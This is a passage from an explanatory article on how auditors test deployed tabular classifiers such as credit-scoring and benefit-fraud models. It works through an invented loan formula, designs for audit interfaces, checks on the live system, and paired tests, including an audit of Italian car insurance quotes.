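# How people audit a deployed classifier with their own inputs and with sampled cases

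## Tabular classifiers, audits and the two kinds of test input

A tabular classifier is a model that assigns a class to a row of named features, such as a person's income, age and prior defaults. The class might be "approve" or "refuse" for a loan, or "high risk" or "not high risk" for a benefit claim. Developers train the model on past rows with known outcomes, then run it on new rows whose outcomes are not yet known. Tabular data are pervasive in healthcare, finance and industry, according to *TabTune* (2025), a paper on a software library for these models.

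An audit tests a classifier against a stated standard. The auditor may be a specialist, a user, or a decision subject, meaning a person the system makes or informs a decision about. Few auditors can inspect the model's internals, but they can often submit a row of data and see the output, or look through a random sample of past cases.

For decades the usual method was the gradient-boosted decision tree, which adds up many small sets of if-then splits, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In the benchmark comparison *TabArena* (2025), boosted trees remained strong, neural networks caught up when given more computing time, and foundation models (networks pretrained on many tables) did best on smaller datasets. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) lists TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 as the leading foundation models and CatBoost, a boosted-tree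 program, as a strong baseline. An auditor without access to a model's internals can apply the same basic tests to all of them, since each takes a row and returns an output. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes software that lets a user edit a row and rerun the model without such access.

### Where such models are in use

Credit scoring is a familiar example. The German credit agency SCHUFA scores consumers from 100 to 999 by adding up points for twelve criteria, and banks use the score alongside other data to decide whether to accept or refuse a loan application. The law firm PwC Legal reports that the twelve criteria replaced about 250 data points, and that on the criterion for payment disruptions, a consumer with none gets 264 points, while one who has only just resolved a disruption gets 100.

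In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions runs a classifier on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the input as real-time claim data and the output as the probability that the request is fraudulent. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25. Citing a letter to Parliament, Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that staff rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, a direct saving of less than £5 million. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one such model deployed and four in development or testing. The department is now trialling a model that helps to choose which existing claims staff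 should review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

A third example is SPARRA, a tool NHS Scotland uses to predict how likely a patient is to have an emergency hospital admission within the next year. Its scores run from 1% (very unlikely) to 99% (very likely), according to slides from the research-computing centre N8 CIR (2023).

### From a row to a decision

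An invented loan model, far simpler than most real ones, makes the steps visible. It takes five features and computes a sum, z:

z = −1.0 + 0.04 × income (thousands) − 0.05 × debt ratio (%) + 0.3 × years in job − 0.8 × prior default (0 or 1) − 0.6 × lives in postcode B (0 or 1)

A second formula turns z into a score between 0 and 1, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where e is about 2.718. The lender treats p as the estimated probability that the applicant will repay, and approves the loan when p is at least 0.5, which is called the threshold.

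Two applicants, Ana and Ben, both live in postcode B and have no prior default. Ana earns 45 thousand, has a debt ratio of 30% and has spent 4 years in her job. Ben earns 80 thousand, has a debt ratio of 20% and has spent 8 years in his job.

| Term | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Income | 0.04 × 45 = +1.8 | 0.04 × 80 = +3.2 |
| Debt ratio | −0.05 × 30 = −1.5 | −0.05 × 20 = −1.0 |
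| Years in job | 0.3 × 4 = +1.2 | 0.3 × 8 = +2.4 |
| Prior default | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode B | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Sum z | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| Score p | 0.475 | 0.953 |
| Decision | refuse | approve |

When z is 0, p is 0.5, so the decision changes where z crosses zero. The inputs for which z is 0 form the decision boundary. With her other features fixed, Ana reaches it at an income of 47.5 thousand. Ben has a lower debt ratio and has been in his job longer, so he would reach it at only 5 thousand. Because the boundary depends on the combination of features, no single income separates approved applicants from refused ones. The lender can also move the boundary without changing the formula. With a threshold of 0.45, Ana would get her loan.

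### The model, the deployed system and the person

The deployed system that an applicant meets includes the classifier's formula, its data preparation, its threshold and any rules that apply before or after it. Suppose the lender's web form passes on income in pounds when the formula expects thousands of pounds. Ana's 45 becomes 45,000, the income term rises from 1.8 to 1,800, and the system approves her. The units error makes the deployed system badly wrong without changing the model.

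The system for benefit advances deliberately separates the model's output from the final decision. The barristers' magazine Counsel describes a risk score with a threshold, above which a request goes to an employee who reviews the evidence and decides whether to pay. The Department for Work and Pensions explains that this employee also receives requests from a control group, sees no risk rating, and does not know that the model generated the referral. Testing the model alone would therefore show which requests it flags, but not whether the claimants get the money.

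It is just as easy to mistake a score for a fact about the person. If the lender changed the constant in its formula from −1.0 to −0.8, Ana's z would rise to 0.1 and her score to 0.525, and she would get the loan with nothing in her life having changed. German consumers have met something similar. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) published complaints from people whose SCHUFA rating had dropped under the new formula, in some cases from "excellent" or "very good" to "acceptable" or lower, although their finances and payment habits were the same as before. (Complaints reach a consumer body because something went wrong, so they cannot show how common such drops were.)

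A probability describes how often something happens across many similar cases. If SPARRA's scores are well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 people who score 30% will have an emergency admission within the year, but the score doesn't show which of them will. People reading a single score easily forget this and over-trust it, meaning they rely on it more than the evidence supports.

### What an audit asks

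Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, describe AI audits as independent evaluations of deployed systems, including checks on how well a system matches the claims people make about it. They add that evaluation is only one phase of an effective audit, which also identifies harms and leads to some remedy. They cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

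In financial auditing, the choice of standard affects what counts as a failure. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) judges British benefit payments against the legislation that sets who should get what. By that standard, overpayments are irregular, and so are underpayments caused by officials' mistakes. But the £3.7 billion that claimants missed in 2025-26 through their own errors counts as regular, because the law entitles them to the higher amount only once they report their circumstances. An auditor who checked whether people received what they were eligible for would have counted that £3.7 billion as a failure.

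The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes workshops in which 17 people without AI expertise audited SPARRA and a prototype for child psychologists. The participants easily spotted possible problems, including some the developers seemed not to have considered, but struggled to work out how to measure them. They also disliked having to mark everything as a pass or a fail.

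An audit of a tabular classifier usually checks whether the output is correct, whether it is consistent, whether the system treats people fairly, or whether it uses the inputs it should.

Judging whether a prediction was correct requires a recorded outcome. Ben's loan will eventually have one, but Ana's will not, because the lender refused her and nobody will find out whether she would have repaid. Sometimes the recorded outcome is itself a judgement. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment* (2025) counts a referral as correct when a member of staff then refuses the payment. By that measure, the model is around three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. This ratio alone does not show how many flagged people were honest. If random selection had a hit rate of 2%, the model's would be 6%, but if random selection had a hit rate of 30%,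 the model's would be 90%.

An auditor checking consistency tests whether the same row always gets the same output and whether nearly identical rows get similar outputs. The loan formula passes the first test by construction. The result of the second depends on whether the auditor compares scores or decisions. Ana would score 0.495 with an income of 47 thousand and 0.505 with 48 thousand, a small difference that reverses the decision. The standard therefore has to specify whether the score or the decision must be stable.

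Fairness standards typically compare groups. The department divides the rate at which the model flags one group by the rate for a comparator group, and treats a ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. It also compares the share of each group's referrals that staff confirmed in the same way. The model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but staff were equally likely to reject the flagged requests of both groups. For some age groups, the model flagged people more often but staff confirmed a smaller share of the referrals, and the department committed to retraining the model. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could measure, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

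The fourth question, about inputs, can have a reassuring answer even when the fairness figures are troubling. The IMA, which monitors how British public bodies uphold the rights of EU citizens after Brexit, looked into the same model. It reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it had received assurance, from material it could not publish, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. This is compatible with a higher referral rate for non-UK nationals, because other features of a claim may correlate with nationality. A feature that carries information about a characteristic missing from the inputs is called a proxy. Postcode B could be one in the loan model, if most of its residents belonged to one ethnic group. The absence of nationality from the inputs could not have settled the matter alone, and the IMA also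 drew on the fairness assessment and the work of other watchdogs before closing the case satisfied with the safeguards.

### Entered inputs and sampled cases

An auditor can test a classifier with entered inputs or sampled cases. An entered input is a case whose feature values the auditor types in or edits. A sampled case is drawn at random from a stated set of real records or of records the developers held out from training.

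Entered inputs show what the system does with a particular case. Suppose an auditor enters Ana's row with one change, so that she no longer lives in postcode B. The sum rises by 0.6, from −0.1 to 0.5, the score becomes 0.622, and the system approves the loan. So for an applicant with Ana's other features, the postcode decides the outcome. The same edit raises Ben's score from 0.953 to 0.973, and the system approves his loan either way.

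Neither test can show how often applicants are refused a loan because of their postcode, and the formula can't either. This happens to a resident of postcode B when the sum without the postcode term is at least 0 but below 0.6. Ana's sum, 0.5, is in that range, and Ben's, 3.6, is not. At one lender, 2 in every 100 applicants from postcode B might fall in that range, and at another 30 in every 100, even if both lenders use the same model and give the same answer for Ana. The share depends on who applies, which an auditor can't learn by typing in cases, however many. If the system refuses 15 of 20 invented applicants, the 75% refusal rate reflects the auditor's choice of applicants.

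Auditors can estimate an overall error rate by sampling cases at random. Britain's benefit statistics use this method, though no classifier is involved. The Department for Work and Pensions cannot recheck every claim, so it examines samples, and in 2025-26 the benefits it sampled made up 91% of spending. The National Audit Office reports that, from these and earlier samples, the department estimated it had overpaid 6.0% of benefit spending excluding the State Pension. It could not have produced that estimate from hand-picked claims, however carefully it examined them. The estimate also doesn't show whether any particular claimant was overpaid.

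Samples of a classifier's decisions have the same limit. Suppose the lender refused 40% of people from postcode B and 25% of everyone else in a large random sample of last year's applications. This is good evidence that refusal rates differed among last year's applicants, but it doesn't show why. People in postcode B may also have lower incomes or shorter job histories, and the sample may contain nobody who matches Ana in everything except her address. To find out what the system would do with such a person, the auditor has to enter the case.

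An auditor can also combine the two sources. They could draw residents of postcode B at random, edit the postcode in each row, resubmit the rows and count the decisions that change. Each edit shows how the postcode affects the decision in one case, and because the cases were drawn at random, the auditor can generalise from the count to all the applicants they sampled from.

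## The audit interface and what it must show

An auditor needs an interface to draw residents of postcode B at random, edit one feature and resubmit the rows. The interface must have a form, a source of cases and a display of the results. Its design affects the findings, because an auditor can learn only from the cases it accepts and the outputs it shows.

### From the input form to the log

The auditor starts with a form that has a field for each feature. Developers often prefill the fields so that a newcomer can press the button and see a result, but every feature the auditor doesn't think to change keeps its prefilled value. Suppose the loan form opens with a debt ratio of 10%, 8 years in the job, no prior default and an address in postcode B, and the auditor changes only the income. The system approves every applicant, even one with no income, who scores 0.574. The auditor might conclude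 that income makes no difference, although for Ana a rise from 45 to 48 thousand changes a refusal to an approval.

Leaving a field empty avoids this problem but creates another, because the software has to handle the blank somehow. If it treats a missing job length as zero, Ana's score falls to 0.214. If it fills in an average of 6 years, her score rises to 0.622 and she gets the loan. The form should either require a value or show the one it has filled in.

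An audit interface also needs to handle features that depend on each other. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes software that helps child-welfare staff in a Colorado county interpret a risk score. The model used a child's age and yes-or-no features for age bands, such as under 1 year old. A user could change one of these features without changing the others, and so describe a child who was both a baby and ten years old. One participant was unsure whether the other features would update automatically. The team merged the linked features into one, and replaced "true" and "false" with plain statements about the child because participants found those labels hard to interpret.

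Each numeric field has a permitted range, and a narrow one can hide a change in the output. If the income slider stops at 45 thousand, an auditor testing Ana's row will never see an approval. A wide range can also hide changes. The What-If Tool charts how the score responds to one feature, using ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the loaded data. In the census data that Wexler and colleagues used to demonstrate it, 90% of people had no capital gains and a few had gains of up to 100,000 dollars, so the ten values would be about 11,000 dollars apart. One of their two models associated small gains with lower income than either no gains or large ones. Values that far apart could miss this dip, but users can set a narrower range by hand.

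The audit form should also accept any input the deployed system accepts. If the lender's application page accepts a debt ratio of 300% but the audit form stops at 100%, auditors can't see how the system handles such an applicant. Warning them that a value lies outside the training data is more useful than blocking it.

A button that shows a random case should be labeled with the set of records it draws from, because last year's applicants, last year's approved applicants and the developers' test set are different groups of people. The software should also count the cases an auditor skips, because someone who keeps pressing the button until an interesting case appears has chosen that case. The What-If Tool shows the loaded cases as dots, and an auditor who clicks on one has chosen it, even if the loaded set is a random sample.

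The auditor needs to see the score, the decision and the threshold side by side. With the decision alone, an auditor who edited Ben's postcode would see two approvals and miss that the postcode had moved his score. Rounding can also mislead the auditor. At an income of 47.4 thousand, Ana's score is 0.499, and a screen that rounds to whole percentages would show a score of 50%, a threshold of 50% and a refusal, which would look like a malfunction.

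The display must also explain what the number measures. Sibyl's scores ran from 1 to 20, with higher scores meaning a greater predicted chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Before the team designed Sibyl, one group of staff in a simulated case review said they didn't know enough about the score's meaning to use it accurately.

For a sampled case, the interface can also show the recorded outcome. It should keep "did not repay" separate from "unknown", because a refused applicant has no repayment record. If the software stores both as 0, every refusal looks like a correct prediction. It helps to hide the outcome until the auditor has written down a judgement, because it is hard to assess a loan impartially after learning that the borrower defaulted.

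Auditors then compare versions of a case, so the interface should keep the original beside each edit and mark what changed. Suppose an auditor raises Ana's income to 50 thousand, then moves her out of postcode B, and her score rises from 0.475 to 0.668. The income edit accounts for 0.050 of the 0.193 rise and the postcode edit for 0.143. If the software overwrites each version with the next, the auditor can easily attribute the whole rise to the postcode edit.

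The interface should automatically log every submission, with all the feature values (including defaults), the score, the decision, the time, the model version, and whether the auditor typed the case or sampled it. Without a log, someone who tries 40 edits and remembers only the 3 striking ones can't report the other 37. A log of sampled cases contains real people's records, so it needs the same protection as the original data.

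### The What-If Tool and its audience

Wexler and colleagues at Google Research built the What-If Tool so that people could examine a model without writing new code each time. The screen has two panels, with controls on the left and cases or results on the right, and three tabs for different parts of the work.

In the Datapoint Editor tab, the user selects a case, changes a value, reruns the model and sees the new score with the size and direction of the change. One model in the census demonstration estimated whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Raising one person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 increased the score from 0.336 to 0.991. The tab can also find the most similar case that received the opposite prediction. The Features tab shows the distribution of each feature's values, so an auditor can check whether an edited value is common or rare. The Performance + Fairness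 tab compares predictions with recorded outcomes, for everyone or for groups defined by one or two features, such as sex and race together.

The last of these tabs also lets the user move the threshold. In an early version, each change rearranged the dots. Designers usually consider this immediate response good practice, but users found the constant movement confusing, and the team replaced the dots in that tab with error tables and curves.

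Wexler and colleagues first intended the tool for a broad audience, including data journalists, activists and civil society groups. After trials with users, they narrowed this to people with some machine-learning experience, because the tool needs a trained model and a dataset, and the people who had both tended to be computer science students, data scientists, product managers and machine-learning practitioners. Better design could not have solved the whole problem, because a journalist investigating a lender can't load a model that the lender won't share.

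The What-If Tool began inside TensorBoard, a dashboard for Google's TensorFlow software. In December 2019 the developers moved its code to a separate repository, partly to control the timing of releases (Wexler, 2019, *What-If Tool code moved to its own repo (out of TensorBoard)*). The version for notebooks (documents that mix code and results) is still available on PyPI, whose *witwidget* page lists release 1.8.1. RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool* dates that release to 12 October 2021 and lists it as the latest as of early 2025. A May 2025 record at Ecosyste.ms shows that the developers had not archived the project and had last changed the repository in September 2024. A release this old may not run with current software, so auditors would need to check this before planning an audit around the tool.

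### Scoring pages, Gradio forms and the PHAWM workbench

Someone without a copy of the model is more likely to start with an interactive scoring page, such as a lender's eligibility checker, where anyone can enter a few details and get an answer. The organisation that publishes the page chooses the fields, the defaults and the wording of the result, usually to help customers rather than auditors. The page rarely provides random cases, recorded outcomes or a log.

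Gradio, an open-source Python library, lets a developer build a similar form for a model with a few lines of code. The developer sets each field's range and starting value and decides whether the page displays the score, the decision or both. The standard form has a flag button that saves a case's inputs and output. Unflagged cases are not saved unless the developer adds a fuller log, so an audit that relied on flags would capture surprising results but miss ordinary ones. The developer can also add a random-case button and a table of saved cases. An auditor who asks for a Gradio form should specify these features in advance.

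A third option is the free, open-source workbench for people without AI expertise that the Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies project (PHAWM) released in February 2026. University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes four stages of an audit. The organisation or person who starts the audit describes the system in non-technical language and invites participants, including people its decisions affect. The participants identify possible good and bad impacts, create metrics for them and judge whether the system meets their criteria. Whoever started the audit then collects the results and can draw up an action plan. University of Sheffield's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* distinguishes the workbench, an online tool, from the project's methodology, which guides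 people through the process.

The workbench starts from an impact that worries someone, whereas a Gradio form starts from a row of data, so the workbench is better suited to deciding what to test. The Glasgow announcement mentions no step in which participants type in their own cases, so an auditor who wants to change Ana's postcode may also need a scoring form. Members of the public helped the project design the workbench. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops about the SPARRA hospital model in which participants wanted to see the progress of the audit, the data behind each metric and the level of performance that would count as a pass. The released tool gives a pass or fail against each participant's criteria.

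### What users found helpful

Sibyl had a page called the Sandbox, similar to the What-If Tool's editor but smaller. Users could change up to four features at a time and see the new score. The page also listed the score that would result from reversing each yes-or-no feature on its own. Another page, Case-Specific Details, listed the features that raised or lowered the current case's score, with bars showing how much each contributed.

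Thirteen child-welfare screeners, who decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse, tried the software on up to seven cases each. After each case, they marked which pages had helped. Across 73 case analyses, they marked the details page as helpful in 67 (91.8%) and the Sandbox in 12 (16.4%). A separate group of 12 data and social scientists gave similar ratings, at 90.7% for the details page and 22.6% for the Sandbox.

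These figures don't show that editing is a poor way to audit a model. The screeners were deciding cases, and in their normal work a team spends only five to ten minutes on each. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the Sandbox helps only people who already have a specific what-if question. The screeners saw value in it as a supervision tool for reviewing the model's predictions and people's decisions, which is much closer to an auditor's work. The details page also opened by default, which may explain part of the gap. Because the ratings were self-reported and the feature values were synthetic, the study couldn't measure whether either page led to better decisions.

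The screeners worried that Sandbox users might take an edit as advice, or as evidence of what would happen to a real child. The same worry applies to audits. If changing a feature lowers the predicted risk, changing it in a family's life wouldn't necessarily make the child safer. A short note beside the result, stating that the edit shows how the model responds, would address this.

The developers of a competing tool, designed for ranking people fairly, compared it with the What-If Tool in a test with 20 participants, mostly graduate students who knew machine learning. Each participant used both tools, in random order, on German credit data to choose people likely to repay while protecting women from discrimination. Participants answered 95% of the shared questions correctly with the developers' tool and 80% with the What-If Tool.

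The developers based 15 tasks on their own account of fair decision-making and compared accuracy on the 9 that the What-If Tool could support. An answer was correct if the participant pointed to the relevant information on the screen. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the newer display made fairness information easier to find. It is weaker evidence about which tool would help an auditor judge a lender correctly, because nobody tested that and the developers who chose the questions had built one of the tools.

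### Checking that the form reaches the deployed system

An audit form that works perfectly may still be connected to a different model from the deployed one, such as an older version or a copy without the lender's rules. An auditor should check for this before drawing any conclusions, and again during a long audit.

Of the things the interface must show, the model version is the easiest to check. The interface should display the model's identifier and the date it went into use. An auditor can also submit the same set of rows at the start and end of every session and compare the scores to the last digit. If any score changes, the earlier and later results may come from different models and shouldn't be counted together.

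Data preparation is harder to verify, because an audit form can bypass the faulty step. For example, a units error in the lender's web form led the system to approve Ana. An audit form that asked for income in thousands and sent the number straight to the model would return 0.475 and a refusal. The auditor would test the model correctly but miss the fault that decided her application. Preparation can also drop a feature, as in a bug that a What-If Tool user found in a production model. The audit form should therefore send its inputs through the same preparation steps as a real application.

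Auditors need to check the threshold separately, because interfaces often set their own. The What-If Tool starts at 0.5 whatever threshold the organisation uses. If the lender raised its threshold to 0.65 and the audit copy stayed at 0.5, Ana's row with a different postcode, which scores 0.622, would be approved in the audit but refused by the lender. An auditor who has scores and decisions for past applications can compare the highest refused score with the lowest approved one. If the lender uses one threshold and no other rules, the threshold is above the highest refused score and at or below the lowest approved score. If the refused and approved scores overlap, something besides the current score and threshold affected the decisions, possibly a rule, a member of staff or a change of version.

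A deployed system may also use inputs that the form doesn't show, such as the time of the application, the type of device or a record from a credit agency. To check for these, the auditor can submit the same row on different days and from different accounts and devices. If the output changes, something other than the visible fields affects it. A stable output is less informative, because a hidden input might have had the same value each time. For example, if the audit form marks every case as an online application, repeating the test won't show how the system treats people who apply at a branch.

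The best single check for all of these problems is to enter the feature values from real past decisions and see whether the form reproduces the recorded results. Suppose Ana's score in the lender's file is 0.475, but the form returns 0.622. The formula z = ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm, converts the scores back into sums of −0.1 and 0.5, a gap of 0.6. If the same gap appears for every resident of postcode B and for nobody else, the form probably isn't using the postcode. In models that don't simply add up their features, the gap will vary, but the mismatched cases are still a good place to start looking.

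For this comparison, the values entered must be the ones the system received at the time. If Ana enters her details a year later, with 5 years in her job, she scores 0.550 and is approved, although nothing is wrong with the form. The cases should date from after the last version change. The auditor should compare the model's output with the recorded output rather than the final decision, which staff may have overridden. If only the decisions were kept, cases near the threshold are the most useful. Ben's approval would match even if the form ignored his postcode, since he scores well above 0.5 either way.

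A few matches are also weak evidence that the form gives the right results. If it gives the wrong result for 5% of past cases, an auditor who re-enters 20 random cases still has a 36% chance of seeing no mismatch. With 60 cases, the chance falls to about 5%.

### Public form, query interface or copy of the model

An auditor's access to the system determines how many of these checks they can run. O’Hara, Fringi and Simpson (2025), in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, present the PHAWM methodology as a clickable decision diagram. Auditors first select whether the system is predictive or generative, then whether access is transparent, translucent or opaque, and their answers determine which steps they follow. For a tabular classifier, the practical options are usually a public form, a query interface (a connection through which a program submits rows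 and receives outputs) or a copy of the model with data.

| | Public form | Query interface | Copy with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Typed in one at a time | Any rows the auditor has, in bulk | Entered cases and random samples |
| Output | Often only a decision | Usually a score | A score for any row |
| Recorded outcomes | None | Only if the auditor already has them | Included if the records contain them |
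| Link to the deployed system | Direct if it is the real application form | Depends on what the provider connects | May lack the current threshold and rules |

An outsider can test cases through a public form without anyone's cooperation, but the work is slow. At two minutes a case, 100 cases take more than three hours. An eligibility checker may also run a simpler model than the one that decides real applications. Using the real application form avoids this problem, but submitting invented details may breach the lender's terms or the law, so an outside auditor should get legal advice or the lender's permission first.

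A query interface lets an auditor test many inputs. They could submit Ana's row at a thousand different incomes, or edit the postcode in ten thousand rows. The auditor still needs a source of rows, and without a random sample of real applicants they can't estimate how often any outcome occurs among applicants. The provider also controls the interface, so it can limit the number of queries or connect the auditor to a test version of the classifier without making this obvious.

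A copy of the model with data allows the widest range of tests, including measuring error rates and comparing groups. Size is seldom an obstacle for tabular data, as Wexler and colleagues estimate that their tool can handle about 100,000 rows on an ordinary laptop. But the copy is separate from the system in daily use, so it can fall out of date, and it may not include the rules applied before and after the model. An auditor with complete access to the model may therefore still be unable to tell what happens to applicants.

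An auditor can avoid many of these problems by combining a copy with limited access to the live system. The auditor runs the large samples on the copy, then asks the lender for permission to submit 60 of the same rows through the real application route. Where the answers differ, applicants would receive the live system's answer, so the auditor should find the cause before relying on the copy's results.

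## Testing with inputs the auditor enters

Once auditors have checked that the form reaches the deployed system, they can start entering their own cases. They run the simplest tests first, because later tests are hard to interpret without those results.

### Repeats and known answers

The auditor begins by submitting the same row several times. Ana's row should return 0.475 every time, to the last digit. If it doesn't, the provider may be running two versions side by side, or the system may be using something the form doesn't show. If only one submission in ten goes wrong, 20 repeats still have a 12% chance of missing the problem. An auditor who can't remove the variation should measure it, because it limits what later tests can detect. If identical rows differ by up to 0.02, a gap of 0.01 between two different rows is no evidence that the system treats them differently.

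Next, the auditor enters a case with a known answer, which they can work out by hand for the loan model. A row of zeros leaves only the constant, so z is −1.0 and the score should be 0.269. With an income of 10 thousand and everything else at zero, z is −0.6 and the score should be 0.354. The 10 thousand of income raises z by 0.4, which gives the coefficient of 0.04. Because this model adds up its features, the auditor could work out the entire formula from six such rows.

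Auditors without a formula can use a published rule instead. Suppose the lender states that it refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 60%. Ben's row with a ratio of 61% scores 0.721, so the model alone would approve him, but under the rule the lender should refuse him. If the form returns an approval, either the form bypasses the rule or the lender doesn't apply it.

### Sweeping one feature through its range

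In a one-feature sweep, the auditor moves one value from low to high and keeps the rest of the row fixed. Here are the results for income, in thousands:

| Income | Ana's score | Ana's decision | Ben's score | Ben's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.130 | refuse | 0.450 | refuse |
| 20 | 0.250 | refuse | 0.646 | approve |
| 40 | 0.426 | refuse | 0.802 | approve |
| 60 | 0.622 | approve | 0.900 | approve |
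| 80 | 0.786 | approve | 0.953 | approve |
| 100 | 0.891 | approve | 0.978 | approve |

Each step adds 0.8 to the sum, but the score changes by different amounts because the formula for p compresses differences near 0 and 1. Ana's score rises by about 0.20 between 40 and 60 thousand and by about 0.11 between 80 and 100 thousand. A boosted-tree model would produce a staircase instead of a smooth curve, since each split treats all values on the same side alike. A sudden jump is therefore not in itself a fault, but the auditor should ask why it occurs at that value.

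A flat line in a sweep chart can be a sign of a bug. Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher at a large technology company who used the What-If Tool on a model that was already in production and predicted a number rather than a class. The researcher loaded a random sample of 2,000 test cases, edited some by hand, and then looked at the tool's sweep charts. For one feature that the researcher had expected to matter a lot, the line was flat in every case they looked at. They suspected that the model was ignoring the feature, so they checked the code and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the live model. The model had learned to use the feature in training, and the bug had gone unnoticed for some time.

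The code confirmed the suspicion, which is good evidence that a sweep can expose such a fault, although one success doesn't show how often sweeps do. It also mattered that the line was flat in every case. If the loan system refused everyone with a prior default before scoring them, an income sweep for one of those applicants would be flat even if the model relied heavily on income. The auditor should repeat a flat sweep from several quite different rows before attributing the result to the model.

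The What-If Tool can also average the sweeps of all the loaded cases into one chart, but the average can hide a feature's effect. If a feature raises the score for half the cases and lowers it equally for the other half, the averaged line is flat and the feature looks unused.

### Checking that more of a good thing never hurts

For some features, the auditor can say in advance which way the score should move. With everything else the same, a higher income should never lower the estimated chance of repayment, and a prior default should never raise it. To test this, the auditor varies the feature across its range and checks whether the score ever moves the wrong way. The loan formula can't fail this test because each coefficient has the same sign everywhere. A more flexible model can fail it, as the census model did when it gave people with small capital gains a lower score than people with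 none.

A failure may come from part of an input's range with few training cases, or from a real pattern whose cause is missing from the row. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, describe a model that predicted fewer complications for pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have denied these patients the treatment that made the prediction true. Someone spotted the problem before the model went into use.

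### Running a paired test

In a paired test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ in one chosen respect. Moving Ana and Ben out of postcode B was such a test. The sum rose by 0.6 for both. This changed Ana's refusal to an approval, but Ben was approved both times, so his decisions did not show the effect.

It helps to repeat the comparison with many starting rows, including some near the threshold, where a small effect can change a decision. The auditor should submit the two rows in each pair close together and in random order, so that a gradual change in the system doesn't look like an effect of the feature. They should also submit some pairs of identical rows as controls. If the standard forbids any use of the feature, the output gaps within test pairs should be no larger or more frequent than those within control pairs. Larger gaps mean that the system uses the feature or something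 derived from it.

### Finding the decision boundary by halving

The sweep places Ana's income boundary between 40 and 60 thousand. To find it more exactly, the auditor takes one income at which the system refuses her and one at which it approves her, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the decision changes. Starting from 45 and 60, the system approves her at 52.5 and 48.75, refuses her at 46.875, approves her at 47.813 and refuses her at 47.344. After these five submissions, the auditor knows that the boundary lies between 47.3 and 47.8. Its true value is 47.5. Searching the whole range from 0 to 100 thousand to the nearest £100 takes ten submissions by this method, while a sweep at the same spacing could take a thousand.

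The method needs only decisions, so it works on public forms that hide the score. It can also measure the effect of postcode on Ben, which his two approvals concealed. With his other features fixed, the system refuses him once his debt ratio passes 80% in postcode B or 92% in postcode A. Ana needs an income of £47,500 to be approved in postcode B but only £32,500 outside it, so for her, living in postcode B is equivalent to earning £15,000 less. This finding is much easier to explain to a lender, or to Ana, than a change in z.

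Halving assumes that the decision changes only once within the interval. If the system approved incomes from 30 to 35 thousand, refused those from 35 to 45 and approved everything above, the search would find one of the boundaries and give no hint of the others. A coarse sweep beforehand usually guards against this. The result also applies only to the row the auditor started from. (Software that generates counterfactuals can search several features at once for a changed decision.)

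### Entering missing, extreme and impossible values

The auditor should then enter the kinds of bad data that applicants and poorly maintained databases produce, such as a blank, a negative number or a length of employment longer than a human lifespan. The system should reject the value with a message or handle it in a way the provider has documented, rather than return an ordinary-looking score without warning.

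Codes for missing data are good inputs to try. Many databases store an unknown number as 999. If the loan system passed that code to the model as 999 years in the job, the job term would be 299.7 and the system would approve anyone with a plausible income and debt ratio. Another common code, −1, can have the opposite effect. Ana's job term would fall from 1.2 to −0.3 and her score to 0.168, and she couldn't know that a missing record had caused it.

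Auditors can enter extreme but possible values to test how the model behaves on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike its training data. An additive formula keeps extrapolating. It subtracts the same amount for each extra point of debt at 300% as at 30%, so Ana would still get a loan with a debt ratio of 300% if her income were just over 385 thousand. A boosted-tree model's score stops changing once a value is past the last split, so debt ratios of 150% and 300% may get the same score. The training data for either model may include no such people, and an auditor can't tell this from the score.

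Results from rows describing people who could not exist show how the system handles bad data. They belong in a separate list from the paired tests, because a provider can fairly object to their use as evidence of how it treats people.

### Paired quotes for Italian car insurance

Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, ran paired tests on a popular price-comparison website. The output was a price rather than a class, but the method is the same as for a classifier. European law forbids insurers to set premiums by gender. In 2014, the Italian insurance regulator also issued non-binding guidance asking companies to make sure that country of birth did not affect their quotes.

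The researchers invented 2,592 driver profiles by combining two genders, six birthplaces, three ages, three cities of residence, two cars, two yearly mileages and six levels of claim history. They removed a sixth of the profiles because Italian law doesn't let 18-year-olds drive the more powerful car, which left 2,160. All the drivers had a job, no spouse and no children.

Over 17 days in July 2020, the researchers submitted the profiles in 180 blocks of 12. Within a block, only gender and birthplace varied. They randomised the order of the blocks and the order of the profiles within each one. They planned to repeat each block's first query at the end of the block as a control, but because of a design flaw they did this for only the last 71 blocks. They collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

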